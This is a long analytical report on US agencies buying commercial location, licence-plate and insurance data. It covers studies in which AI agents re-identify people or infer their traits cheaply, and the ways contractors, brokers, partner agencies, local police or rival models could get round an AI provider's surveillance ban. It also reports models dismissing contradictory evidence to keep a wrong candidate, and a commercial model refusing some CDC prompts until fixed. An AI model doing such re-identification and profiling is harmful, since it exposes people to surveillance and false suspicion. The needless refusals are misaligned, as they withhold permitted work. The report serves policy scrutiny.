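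The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) gave up Webloc after a similar inquiry. At a hearing, an ATF official said the bureau had not used the system in a criminal case because it had no policy for doing so. Wyden's office then asked for a briefing. On June 12, 2026, ATF told staff for Wyden and Representative Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, that it had run 341 searches. Of these, 55 were for training and demonstrations, 64 related to violent crime, and 222 were tied to active ATF case numbers, according to Biometric Update.

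The 222 searches are hard to reconcile with the statement at the hearing. ATF may have meant that it had never used the results in a prosecution, but it has not publicly explained the distinction. The total also does not show how many people the searches affected, because a single search can return every phone recorded in an area.

A prosecutor and a judge had also raised concerns about using Webloc in criminal investigations. On June 18, ATF told the lawmakers that its director had decided to end the contract. Senator Ron Wyden's office announced the decision in *Wyden, Cloud Secure Major Privacy Victory* (2026) and said ATF would review all its contracts for illegal location data. ATF described Webloc as a "pilot". In a statement quoted by CyberScoop, it said the tool "does not meet our needs" and that it was not using any other service based on advertising data.

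The cancellation shows that oversight can end a purchase, at least when both parties in Congress take an interest and a court has begun to ask questions. But ATF cited its needs rather than the law, so it has not ruled out buying similar data later. As of September 2026, AI Analytics had not found a contract record confirming the termination.

Penlink also advertises "AI-driven analysis" on its website. An agency that buys both records and AI analysis from one vendor may not deal directly with a broker or a model provider.

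### The FBI's current practice

The FBI took the opposite course to ATF, although both belong to the Justice Department. At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on March 18, 2026, Wyden asked FBI Director Kash Patel to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not commit, saying the bureau "uses all tools". FedScoop (2026) reported that Patel confirmed the FBI was buying data and using it in law enforcement operations.

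Patel also said the purchases were consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, and had produced "some valuable intelligence", as quoted by Uren (2026). That act includes the Stored Communications Act, which is easy to comply with when buying from a broker because it does not cover most of them. Patel testified three months before the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*.

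In the quoted answer, Patel did not name the seller, product or price, or say how many people the data covered. Uren thought the testimony made the previously theoretical risk of abuse feel more immediate. That seems fair, although the testimony is better evidence that the FBI buys data than of how the FBI uses it. The different decisions at ATF and the FBI suggest that a federal agent's access to this data depends largely on who runs the agency.

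### From insurance claims to license plates

Agencies can buy much more than phone location data, which has received most of the attention. In July 2026, 404 Media published a leaked list of the analytical tools available across ICE. Cushing, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, noted that the list apparently dates from 2024, so ICE may have since dropped or replaced some of the tools. The list also lacks two newer DHS tools, ELITE and ImmigrationOS.

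The list includes location data harvested from smartphones and ISO ClaimSearch, a database of property and casualty insurance claims and vehicle information. ICE can search a nationwide collection of license plate sightings compiled by Vigilant Solutions and its partners. Clearview AI offers facial recognition, though according to the list, staff receive access only "under specific circumstances". Another tool, Insight, helps identify the owners of websites, even some who have used a privacy service to hide their names. ICE also has tools for monitoring social media and for approaching people online under a false identity.

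Some items on the list are not purchases from data brokers. For example, ICE has access to complaints that consumers sent to the FTC and to the Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols. The list also does not show how often officers use each tool or against whom. It does show that an ICE employee may have access to several kinds of commercial records at once. For instance, a license plate sighting places a car on a street, and an insurance record may link that car to a person.

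*The Federal Government Has a New Plan to Access Your Private Data*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites 404 Media's reporting that airlines had sold passengers' flight data to DHS and that ICE was searching insurance claims and medical bills to find people to deport. These sales differ from the trade in app data because the records come from a business that the person knowingly dealt with. Someone who books a flight has to give the airline a name and an itinerary, and can't avoid this by changing a phone's settings.

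A ban that covered only location data would miss most of these products.

### Who has to report purchases

The 2022 report by advisers to the Director of National Intelligence found that the intelligence agencies were collecting more and more commercial data but did not know how much they had, what types it included or what they were doing with it. The director's office (ODNI) released a partly declassified version in June 2023 after pressure from Wyden and a records request from EPIC, according to *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* (Baumohl, 2023).

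The advisers wanted more refined policies for acquiring and handling the data, which they considered increasingly powerful for intelligence and increasingly sensitive for privacy, CBS News reported. They did not recommend a general halt. Avril Haines, the director at the time, promised to publish as much as possible of a new framework. The framework appeared in May 2024 and included guidance on cataloguing commercial data, according to ODNI's *Commercially Available Information Fact Sheet* (2024). The policy that replaced it that December requires annual reports within the agencies and to Congress, and a public report every two years.

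According to Sherman, the first public report, from September 2026, gave only a partial account of uses and spending. If ODNI keeps to its schedule, the next one will come in 2028.

The office was meanwhile working on a central portal to make commercial data, including phone locations derived from mobile ads, easier for the intelligence agencies to use, according to contract documents obtained by The Intercept (2025). The agencies had found that too many companies were selling too much data for each agency to manage separately. A single portal could make it much simpler to inventory the data and log searches. It could also give an analyst at one agency access to data that only another agency would otherwise have bought.

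Federal law enforcement agencies publish nothing comparable. ATF's 341 searches are known because congressional staff asked, and the amount ICE committed to Penlink is known from public federal spending records. There are no equivalent figures for the FBI. Part of the FBI belongs to the intelligence community, so ODNI's reporting rules probably apply to some of its purchases, but not to data it buys for ordinary criminal investigations.

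The gap matters because a person is far more likely to face consequences from a search by ICE, ATF or the FBI than from one by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

### Hidden sellers and hidden buyers

The purchases fall into eight cases.

| Buyer | Known links between the source and the buyer | Known scale | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command | Someone who combined data from several apps | One app had 98 million downloads worldwide | Motherboard, 2020 |
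| Defense Intelligence Agency | An unnamed vendor and another federal agency | Phone locations worldwide | Agency memorandum and The New York Times, 2021 |
| Military and intelligence agencies | Brokers, Near Intelligence and contractors | Over a billion devices, by Near's count | The Wall Street Journal |
| Military branches and the NSA | An unnamed vendor, in the NSA's case | Over 100 billion records a day in the military's database | Press reports and NSA letter, released 2024 |
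| CBP, ICE and the Secret Service | Venntel and its suppliers | CBP's evaluation ran for nearly five years | Government records and inspector general, 2023 |
| ICE | Penlink | $2,284,750 for Penlink licenses | Press reports and spending record, 2025 |
| ATF | Penlink | 341 searches | Hearing and congressional inquiry, 2026 |
| FBI | Unknown | Unknown | Director's testimony, 2026 |

In six of the eight purchases, the agency got the data through at least one intermediary, not directly from the companies that first collected it. The six include ICE's order from Penlink, which counts only if the press reports about Webloc are correct. The intermediaries made it hard to tell which apps or advertising networks a given record came from. The internet-traffic and FBI purchases may have worked the same way, but the NSA's letter and Patel's quoted answer do not identify the sellers.

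In two of the six cases, an intermediary also obscured the buyer. The Defense Intelligence Agency paid for data that another agency bought, and Near's customers were contractors. In both cases, a broker checking only its own customer list could truthfully have said that it had never sold anything to the agency that ended up with the data.

Intermediaries can exist for innocent reasons. Negotiating with thousands of app developers would be impractical for an agency, and one agency may buy for several others to save money. But the effect on outsiders is the same whether or not anyone meant to hide anything.

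Most of these purchases became public only after reporters, courts, Congress or an inspector general intervened, often years after the purchases began. The ICE order is a partial exception because the government routinely publishes its contracts. But a model provider that checked the spending record before licensing its model to ICE would have found a description of software for open-source research, with no mention of phone location data.

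## What a language model adds to purchased records

An agency that has bought app locations or license plate sightings still has to work out what the records mean. Software has long helped with this. Palantir's Gotham platform combined separate streams of data well before language models arrived, and ICE has used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to link records across government and commercial databases, according to Just Security.

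These older tools mostly join tables. If the same phone number appears in an insurance claim and a visa application, the software links the two records. This works only if both tables share an identifier and somebody has already sorted the information into categories such as name and phone number.

A general-purpose language model can process reports, transcripts and posts as they are, and estimate from their content and style whether two of them come from the same person. It can also infer traits that no field in the database records, given only an instruction. Earlier statistical methods could infer traits too, but they typically had to learn from large sets of labeled examples, which are hard to assemble for location trails, according to *HiCoTraj* (2025). An analyst can also ask the model open questions about everyone in a dataset. Just Security gives the example "Who in this dataset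 holds 'unAmerican' views?"

Much surveillance doesn't require a language model. An agency only has to search by place and time to list the phones that regularly visit a certain mosque, as Venntel's customers already could. The model does work that used to need a person, such as identifying a phone's owner or drawing conclusions about the owner from the records.

### Putting names to records

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tested whether AI agents could name a phone's owner from its location trail. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. The researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland. To protect the volunteers' privacy, they simulated three weeks of GPS signals around each person's real home and workplace, modeled on the characteristics of a real broker's dataset.

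The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, first found where the phone was at night and during working days. They converted both places into addresses and looked up the home in the Swiss building register, since a single-household house identifies a person more clearly than an apartment block does. Then they searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who fit. If the evidence was too weak at any stage, the run stopped.

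The agents offered a name in 19 cases and were right in 18. Those 18 were 42% of all the volunteers, and 72% of the 25 whom the researchers judged identifiable after searching the web themselves. An attempt cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average. In a similar 2007 study, Krumm used two weeks of real GPS data from 172 drivers and a free online directory, and identified about 5% of them.

Thees and colleagues call their result a proof of concept, which is fair, since it covers 43 people in a country with good public registers. Real location data may be noisier than their simulation, but it also shows which clubs and restaurants people go to, which could make them easier to identify.

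Written text gives a model more clues. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with web search on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then asked the agent to work out who each person was. The agent named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for the others. Processing each profile cost $1 to $4.

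The same researchers also compared the older method with language models by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The older method reduced each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as cities, employers and programming languages, and looked for the closest overlap. The new method used a series of language models to summarize people's posts, draw up a shortlist and then compare the candidates in detail. When the researchers required 99% of the matches to be correct, the older method found 0.1% of the accounts and the language models found 45%.

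These rates are probably too high for the general public, because people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are not trying very hard to hide. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gives some idea of how much lower the rate could be for other people. Wen and Li generated 822 mock interviews from public information about people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the best of 15 model setups identified 48% of those people. When they looked for the people behind 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published in anonymized form, they could verify only 43 matches (3.4%). They used a smaller model for the real interviews, which may explain part of the gap.

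Three of the models in the mock-interview test named between 15% and 28% of the people without web search, using what they had learned in training. Running a model on a closed network therefore does not entirely prevent an agency from using it to put names to records.

### Guessing what people are like

An agency may care more about a person's politics or religion than their name. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) examined how much a language model could infer about people from ads alone. The 891 Australian Facebook users in the study had installed a browser plugin that recorded the more than 435,000 ads they saw, and had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read the ads and guessed six traits for each user.

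Given a short briefing on Australia, the model correctly guessed gender for 76% of users and party preference for 42%. A random choice among the five party options would be right 20% of the time. The model's age guesses were off by about one bracket on average, and its income guesses were little better than chance.

Six human annotators who reviewed a sample of 100 browsing sessions scored an average of 25% on party preference, compared with the model's 32%. The model was also 52 times faster, but on this evidence its main advantage over a human analyst is its price, which was 223 times lower.

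*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) tested models on richer data. In the study, 465 US participants let the researchers' app send their contacts, calendar entries, current location and ten photos each to two of Meta's Llama 3 models. The participants rated 49% of the resulting inferences as accurate, 17% as somewhat accurate, and 31% as somewhat or extremely inaccurate. In one case, a model inferred that a user probably leaned Democratic partly from how the neighborhood had voted. That reasoning would assign many people their neighbors' politics if it were applied to a whole city.

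Newer models would probably beat both sets of results, but they cannot recover what the records don't contain. The ads in the Australian study may have revealed little about income.

### The price of reading everyone's file

The following calculation is an illustration and does not describe any known program. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing* page. Suppose an agency had a file of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, on each of 270 million adults, roughly the adult population of the United States:

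270 million people × 10,000 tokens = 2.7 trillion tokens

At $1 per million tokens, a model could read every file for $2.7 million.

A dollar per million input tokens is now a high price for a small model. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% in July 2026, to 20 cents, three weeks after introducing the GPT-5.6 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists 10 cents for prompts of this length, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 for a much more capable model. Providers charge separately for what a model writes, so the table also includes a 500-token summary of each person.

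| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | Reading 2.7 trillion tokens | Writing the summaries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $270,000 | $67,500 | $337,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $540,000 | $162,000 | $702,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $21.6 million | $5.4 million | $27 million |

The lowest total is about a seventh of what ICE committed to its Penlink order. At 250 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read each file, so reading them all would take 67,500 analysts a working year.

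An agency could save money by using a cheap model together with a better one. Lermen and colleagues did this by having a cheaper model pick the most likely candidate and a stronger one check it. If Haiku read everyone's file and passed 1% of them to Fable, the total cost would be about $600,000.

The sum leaves out most of what such a program would cost. The agency would also have to buy the data, work out which records belong to the same person, and pay for storage, engineers and secure computers. List prices may not apply on classified networks. If a single location signal takes about 25 tokens, a 10,000-token file would hold only roughly three weeks of signals at the rate Gravy Analytics collected them. Ordinary software would therefore have to condense the data first.

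Looking people up online would cost more than reading about them. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, and OpenAI's *Pricing* page lists the same rate, so ten searches per person would add $27 million. At $2.24 a person, the Swiss experiment's method would cost about $600 million for the whole population and might leave more than half of them unnamed. But an agency may be able to buy the names from a company that matches them to advertising IDs.

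The largest omission may be the cost of checking the answers.

### One percent of 270 million

If a model makes a mistake about 1% of the adults in this example, 2.7 million people have something false in their files. One percent is optimistic, since 1 of 19 names was wrong in the Swiss experiment and about 1 in 10 in the Hacker News experiment.

The problem gets worse when an agency looks for something rare. The share of people on a list who belong there is

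(*p* × *t*) / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of the population with the trait, *t* is the share of those people whom the model flags, and *f* is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 is planning political violence, which makes 27,000 people, and that the model flags 99% of them and 1% of everyone else. The list would contain 26,730 people who belong on it and about 2.7 million who do not. Roughly 99 out of every 100 entries would be wrong, even though the model is 99% accurate.

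Lermen and colleagues used a similar formula, with an extra term for people matched to the wrong account, and got a result more favorable to the attacker. They calculated that even if only one user in 10,000 had an account to find, one version of their method could find at least 9% of those accounts with 90% of its answers correct. That would require wrongly matching no more than about one in a million of the users who had no match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such users and found no confident false matches. Even one would have ruled the result out, but 5,000 users are far too few to establish an error rate of one in a million.

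An agency could have the model rate its confidence in each answer and keep only the confident ones. In Wen and Li's tests, this raised the share of correct names from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest setups that could search the web. But the accuracy of answers with the same confidence rating varied with the model and its access to web search. Gemini 3.1 Pro's "very high" confidence answers were correct 97% of the time, but its "high" confidence answers were correct only 44% of the time. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's "very high" answers fell from 99% correct to 55% when it lost access to web search. An integrator that swapped models, or moved one onto a closed network, would need to measure the accuracy of each confidence rating again.

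Models can also explain away evidence against their answer. When the researchers planted false details in the interviews, several dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors and kept their candidate. This was sometimes correct in the test, but it could also keep the wrong person on a list.

Purchased records may already contain mistakes when the model reads them. Radway and colleagues cite earlier research by Neumann and others, which found that major data brokers correctly identified people's gender and age group only 24.4% of the time on average.

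Human review may not catch false entries. Just Security warns of automation bias, the tendency to presume that a computer's output is correct, and an analyst may also expect more blame for ignoring a real threat than for acting on a false one. A person wrongly left on the list may then face extra questioning at the border or a place on a watchlist that is almost impossible to challenge. Reviewing each of the 2.7 million false entries in the example for one hour would occupy 1,350 analysts for a year and cost far more than producing the list, so an agency with a tight budget would be under pressure to skip the review.

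### The limit that labor used to set

The Army needed many agents to compile its Vietnam-era files on Americans. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used by governments from the United States to China and describes a dramatic drop in the cost and labor of sustaining large-scale surveillance. Analysis used to be the expensive step, and the expense protected people agencies had no particular reason to investigate. Once an agency holds the records, a cheap model largely removes that protection, and US law does little to replace it.

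A provider's ban could restore some of it, but only if the ban covers analysis of records the agency already has. Limits on the number of searches would achieve little, because one instruction can apply to an entire dataset. The provider also cannot count on the model to refuse. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block this kind of work, because it breaks down into summarizing, searching and ranking, each of which looks harmless on its own.

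## How contractors and partner agencies can carry out a banned analysis

An agency that has agreed not to run a provider's model on purchased records about Americans can still look for someone else to do the work, or for another model. It could do so in five main ways. The table assumes that the provider's ban clearly covers analyzing records already bought.

| Arrangement | Who would break a promise | Could the provider know? | Evidence |
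|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor runs the model and delivers a report | The contractor | Yes, if it monitors the service the contractor uses | Anthropic refused contractors' requests in 2025 |
| A broker builds the model into a product and sells scores or summaries | The broker, unless the provider approved the product | It may know the product, but not how customers use it | Documented for social media posts |
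| A partner agency without the ban does the analysis | Probably nobody | No | Possible, with a precedent in data purchases |
| Local police search for a federal agency | The police, if their terms forbid it | Yes, if the search logs are honest | Documented for license plates |
| The work moves to another company's model | Nobody | No | Possible; the Pentagon has already excluded Claude |

### Reports from a contractor

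When a contractor runs the model from its own account, the agency receives only a report. Even if the agency promised not to "use" the model for surveillance, it can argue that it used only the report. The contractor is the one in breach, if it accepted the usage policy.

Some contractors have asked for permission first. In September 2025, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had recently turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies, refusing to make an exception to its policy for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. The article relied on two senior officials who spoke anonymously, and Anthropic declined to comment. The officials were complaining about the policy, so they had reason to stress the trouble it caused, but their account fits its wording. Gizmodo quoted the policy as barring customers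 from, among other things, tracking a person's "physical location, emotional state, or communication" without consent.

If the officials were right, the ban stopped at least some contractors from using Claude for this work. The officials did not name the contractors, and it is unclear whether those firms gave up or found another model. A contractor that went ahead without asking would not have been refused, so the officials' complaints would not cover it.

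Anthropic's chance of noticing such a contractor depends on which version of Claude the contractor uses. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In 2025, that version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with outside partners to fix it. A contractor using the same service for surveillance might leave similar traces, but one using Claude Gov on a closed network would not.

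The court also found that defense contractors sell the government products that contain Claude or were built with its help. If a contractor had Claude write a program that matches phones to home addresses, then ran the program without Claude, Anthropic might see ordinary-looking code but none of the personal records.

### Scores and summaries from a broker

A broker can sell an agency a finished product without handing over the underlying records. 404 Media reported, for example, that Locate X let the Secret Service follow a phone's movements over time. If a broker built a language model into such a product, the agency would be buying the model's conclusions and might not know which model produced them.

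Social media companies have already tried to control a similar chain, in which they supplied users' posts to software firms that served the police. Geofeedia, one of those firms, claimed 500 law enforcement and public safety clients. Cagle (2016) reported in *Facebook, Instagram, and Twitter Provided Data Access for a Surveillance Product* that Instagram gave the firm a stream of public posts with any attached locations, Facebook gave it posts by topic, and Twitter, through a subsidiary, let Geofeedia search its database of public tweets.

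Twitter had long prohibited the sale of its data for surveillance, and in February 2016 it added contract terms to strengthen the ban. That July, Geofeedia was still advertising its product to police as a way to monitor protests. The ACLU of California discovered this through records requests to 63 law enforcement agencies and told the platforms. Facebook and Instagram cut off Geofeedia's access on September 19. Twitter sent a cease-and-desist letter and then suspended access on October 11, the day the ACLU published its findings.

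Facebook said Geofeedia had violated its terms of service, according to *Firm linked to social media surveillance loses data access* (2016). But Cagle pointed out that neither Facebook nor Instagram had a public policy specifically prohibiting developers from using the data for surveillance. Only Twitter had clearly banned this in advance, and it was the slowest of the three to end Geofeedia's access.

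The ACLU found the breach because Geofeedia had been emailing police departments, whose correspondence is often open to records requests. These requests would uncover much less about a contractor's work for an intelligence agency.

Twitter treated Dataminr differently. Dataminr, which Twitter partly owned for years, scans the full stream of public tweets and alerts customers to breaking events. Twitter sells that stream to few others. After another ACLU investigation, Twitter made Dataminr cut off all 77 fusion centers, where federal and local police share intelligence. The centers had been able to search billions of current and past tweets and track posts by location, according to the ACLU's *Twitter Cuts Off Fusion Spy Centers’ Access to Social Media Surveillance Tool* (2016). Dataminr promised not to give government customers data or features that allowed "any form of surveillance", but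 it kept selling news alerts to police.

Many of those alerts were about protests. In 2020, Dataminr sent Minneapolis police an alert with a tweet that read "Peaceful protest at Lake & Lyndale" (The Intercept, *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr*, 2020). Between April and July 2022, it alerted the US Marshals Service to dozens of protests, many of them for abortion rights (The Intercept, *U.S. Marshals Spied on Abortion Protesters Using Dataminr*, 2023). It alerted Los Angeles police to more than 50 protests between October 2023 and April 2024, at least a dozen of them before the protest began (The Intercept, 2025). A Dataminr employee also emailed the department about a planned protest that the company's software had apparently missed.

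Twitter's terms prohibited "monitoring sensitive events" and gave protests as an example. The alerts appear to be a clear breach, yet in 2020 Twitter told The Intercept that the police product complied with its policy. Dataminr maintained that it developed the product with Twitter's input and that customers were not allowed to use it for surveillance. Both companies argued that passing on public posts was not surveillance. When reporters asked about an alert that gave the location of a group of protesters, Dataminr replied that the alert was about a blocked intersection.

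Police had promised Dataminr not to conduct surveillance, and Dataminr had made a similar promise to Twitter, which was satisfied. Despite these agreements, police still learned about peaceful protests from the posts of people attending them. *Elon Musk Fought Government Surveillance — While Profiting Off Government Surveillance* (The Intercept, 2024) quotes a 2023 email exchange in which a Secret Service official told Dataminr that "the whole point of this contract" was to use the information for law enforcement. In the same exchange, Dataminr assured the agency that all its public sector customers, including dozens with law enforcement duties, had accepted the terms governing Dataminr's access to tweets.

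Twitter knew Dataminr's product well, and reporters repeatedly asked it about the alerts. But it owned a stake in Dataminr and charged fees for the data, which gave it a financial reason to interpret its own rule generously. A model provider that depends on an integrator for sales would have a similar incentive.

Twitter, now called X, has since made its rule harder to judge. Its public guidance prohibits surveillance by "any entity" and adds "Period", but its standard license prohibits surveillance "unless explicitly approved otherwise by X in writing". Dataminr's agreement with X is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether its alerts break the ban or fall under a private exception.

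### Whose model is inside the product

Dataminr is also the clearest example of a police-alert company with language models in its products. Dataminr says it first built and integrated its own in 2022, to write the descriptions that accompany alerts. It has since announced AI agents that search the wider internet and write up the context of an event, according to HSToday. Both claims come from the company, and sources inside Dataminr had earlier told The Intercept that human analysts did most of the work. But if a company runs on its own models, a ban by Anthropic or OpenAI does not affect it.

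It is less clear what other vendors use. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a deal under which the Department of Homeland Security would use Palantir's platforms to produce risk assessments and link analyses from enforcement databases, financial records, travel data and other sources. The platforms apply "machine learning models and rules-based analytics", which could mean many kinds of software. Palantir built Claude into a product for the Pentagon, but that does not prove Homeland Security's version contains Claude or any other language model. Penlink advertises "AI-driven analysis", which is just as vague.

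The public evidence here therefore does not show whether any data broker's product contains a commercial provider's language model, or which provider's model it would be. Anyone assessing a particular product should ask the vendor to name the model and check the department's public AI inventory, which lists hundreds of uses.

### A partner agency without the ban

Different agencies can use the same model under different terms. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed some intelligence work that its commercial policy did not, while in 2025 the company was limiting what the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE could do with Claude. Other providers may have accepted an "any lawful use" term from the Pentagon and kept their usual policies for everyone else.

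Suppose ICE had agreed not to use a provider's model to analyze purchased location data, and a Pentagon office had a contract for the same model without that restriction. ICE could send its data to the office and receive a list of names and addresses. The office would be acting within its contract, and ICE could say it had never used the model. The provider could object only if ICE had also promised not to commission such an analysis or accept its results. If the office worked on a classified network, the provider would probably never find out.

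This example is hypothetical, but agencies already divide up this kind of work. The Defense Intelligence Agency paid another agency to buy phone locations on its behalf, though that arrangement concerned data and not a model. Agencies can have good reasons to help one another, such as a shortage of analysts, so a drafter can't treat every transfer between agencies as an attempt to escape a ban.

### Local police as searchers

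A federal agency can use a surveillance system without being its customer, as with Flock Safety, a company that sells license plate cameras to police and local governments. Each camera records the plate, make and color of passing cars. Police can search their own cameras' records and use a national lookup tool to search records that other departments share. *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the network has more than 100,000 cameras.

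ICE has no contract with Flock, but local police have searched Flock's camera network on ICE's behalf. Search logs from the Danville, Illinois, police department showed more than 4,000 searches that officers around the country had made at the federal government's request, as an informal favor to it, or with a possible immigration focus, according to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*. Officers had to enter a reason for each search, and some typed only "ICE".

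Illinois police gave ICE access to surveillance cameras even though the state prohibits the use of license plate data for immigration enforcement, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*. California police also illegally shared plate data with agencies in other states, which then ran searches for ICE, according to 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System*.

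The reporting led Flock to introduce safeguards, including easier ways for police to avoid sharing data with federal agencies. Flock now says publicly that it does not work with ICE. But in January 2026, police from Florida's Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission made 38 immigration searches that included cameras at a university in Indiana. Each search covered more than 5,000 of Flock's local networks, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The state had enrolled nearly 800 of the commission's officers in the federal 287(g) program, which gives state and local police some powers to enforce immigration law.

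No one seems to have broken a promise in the Florida case. Flock told 404 Media that its customers own their data and decide how to use it within the law. It blocks immigration searches where the law forbids cooperation with federal immigration authorities, and elsewhere it lets customers decide. Florida encourages cooperation, so the wildlife officers did what their state wanted. ICE had promised Flock nothing. Flock's statement that it does not work with ICE can be accurate even though ICE benefits from its cameras.

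A ban that names only federal agencies would have the same weakness. Police in more than 2,300 departments assist ICE, according to *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026). A department that licensed a language model through a vendor could analyze records for ICE in much the same way. The department would breach the provider's ban if the vendor had passed it on, but its officers might reasonably see the work as local policing, especially after joining the 287(g) program.

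The early searches were easy to recognize in Flock's logs because officers wrote down what they were doing. The logs have since become less reliable. Authorities have advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons, according to 404 Media, and Flock has made the entries less specific. Chad Marlow of the ACLU, quoted by Wilkins, has seen searches whose stated reason was "hehehe" or "LOL". A provider that asks users to state their purpose should expect vague or meaningless answers from anyone who wants to hide it.

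Police may not need to run a search, because Flock's cameras can compare every passing plate with lists from the FBI's national crime database. One list in use across the country targets immigrants on ICE's behalf, according to *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), a post by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A language model could similarly check each new record against a standing instruction, without a new request from an analyst.

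### Another company's model

An agency can also avoid a ban by changing providers. At the February 2026 meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth said that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Vendors' policies differed. In 2025, OpenAI prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to mean that police could conduct lawful monitoring.

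Anyone using an open-weight model does not even need to find a willing provider. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Meta's Llama 3, which Radway and colleagues used in their smartphone experiment, is one example. The license may forbid certain uses, but the developer normally cannot see how people use their copies or switch those copies off.

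In either case, nobody breaks a promise to the original provider, which may notice only that it has lost a customer. The Pentagon has already excluded Claude from its systems and must now use other models for work Claude used to do, but this doesn't show that it has used one of them to analyze purchased records about Americans.

### Does substitution make a ban pointless?

If an agency can get the same analysis from a rival within a week, a ban seems to lose the provider a sale without protecting anyone. Several companies offer small, cheap models that are probably good enough to summarize records and sort people into broad groups, which supports this objection.

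In the Dataminr case, Twitter's ban did not keep protest alerts from the police, even though Twitter was in a stronger position than any model provider. Only Twitter could sell the full stream of tweets, while customers can replace Claude with a rival's model for many tasks.

Yet Twitter's rules did take some powerful tools away from police. Geofeedia lost its access, and fusion centers could no longer use Dataminr to search years of tweets or track posts by location. In 2020, The Intercept found that Dataminr still seemed to observe some of these limits, even as it sent police the times and places of protests. An alert about a rally intrudes on the people there, but it's less dangerous to them than a searchable record of everything they have posted.

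A ban can also delay contractors, particularly in classified work. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In September 2025, the officials who spoke to Albergotti complained that Claude was sometimes the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. In those cases, a contractor that Anthropic refused would have had to wait for a competitor or settle for a weaker model. If Hegseth was right five months later about the number of alternatives, this obstacle did not last long.

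The Pentagon did not treat AI models as interchangeable. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions. The department kept negotiating with Anthropic even after declaring it a supply-chain risk, and in August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government was discussing the use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. These events reflect Claude's general value to the government and do not show that surveillance requires it.

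How much a better model helps with surveillance depends on the task. Summarizing a file takes little skill, but identifying the person behind an anonymous interview is much harder, and the models in Wen and Li's tests varied widely in how well they did it. An agency forced to use a weaker model might fail to identify many people, but it might also misidentify more, so a ban could protect some people while exposing others to false suspicion.

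Running an open-weight model adds the cost of computers and engineers, but a large agency that can already buy and store location data on millions of people can probably afford them. The expense might discourage a small contractor or police department more.

A public ban also lets outsiders check whether companies follow it. Because Twitter's written rules prohibited monitoring protests, reporters could ask why Dataminr was doing it, and the companies had to defend an awkward definition of surveillance. The alerts continued despite the publicity. But Anthropic's refusal to drop its ban led to the reports about commercial data and prompted Wyden's questions to its rivals. If Anthropic had quietly granted an exception, as X's license allows X to do, the public might have learned nothing about the Pentagon's demand.

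## Wording a ban so that it covers purchased data

A promise like "no mass surveillance of Americans" leaves most of its meaning to whoever interprets it later. A drafter who wants it to cover purchased data has to decide whether it applies to analysis as well as collection, which data sources count, whom it protects, and how many people must be affected for surveillance to count as "mass". The drafter also has to decide whether the ban covers only intentional acts by the customer, and whether it still applies when the law permits the use. OpenAI and Anthropic have answered these questions differently, and each company's terms for the Pentagon differ from its public ones. The same questions apply to terms from Google, Microsoft or xAI.

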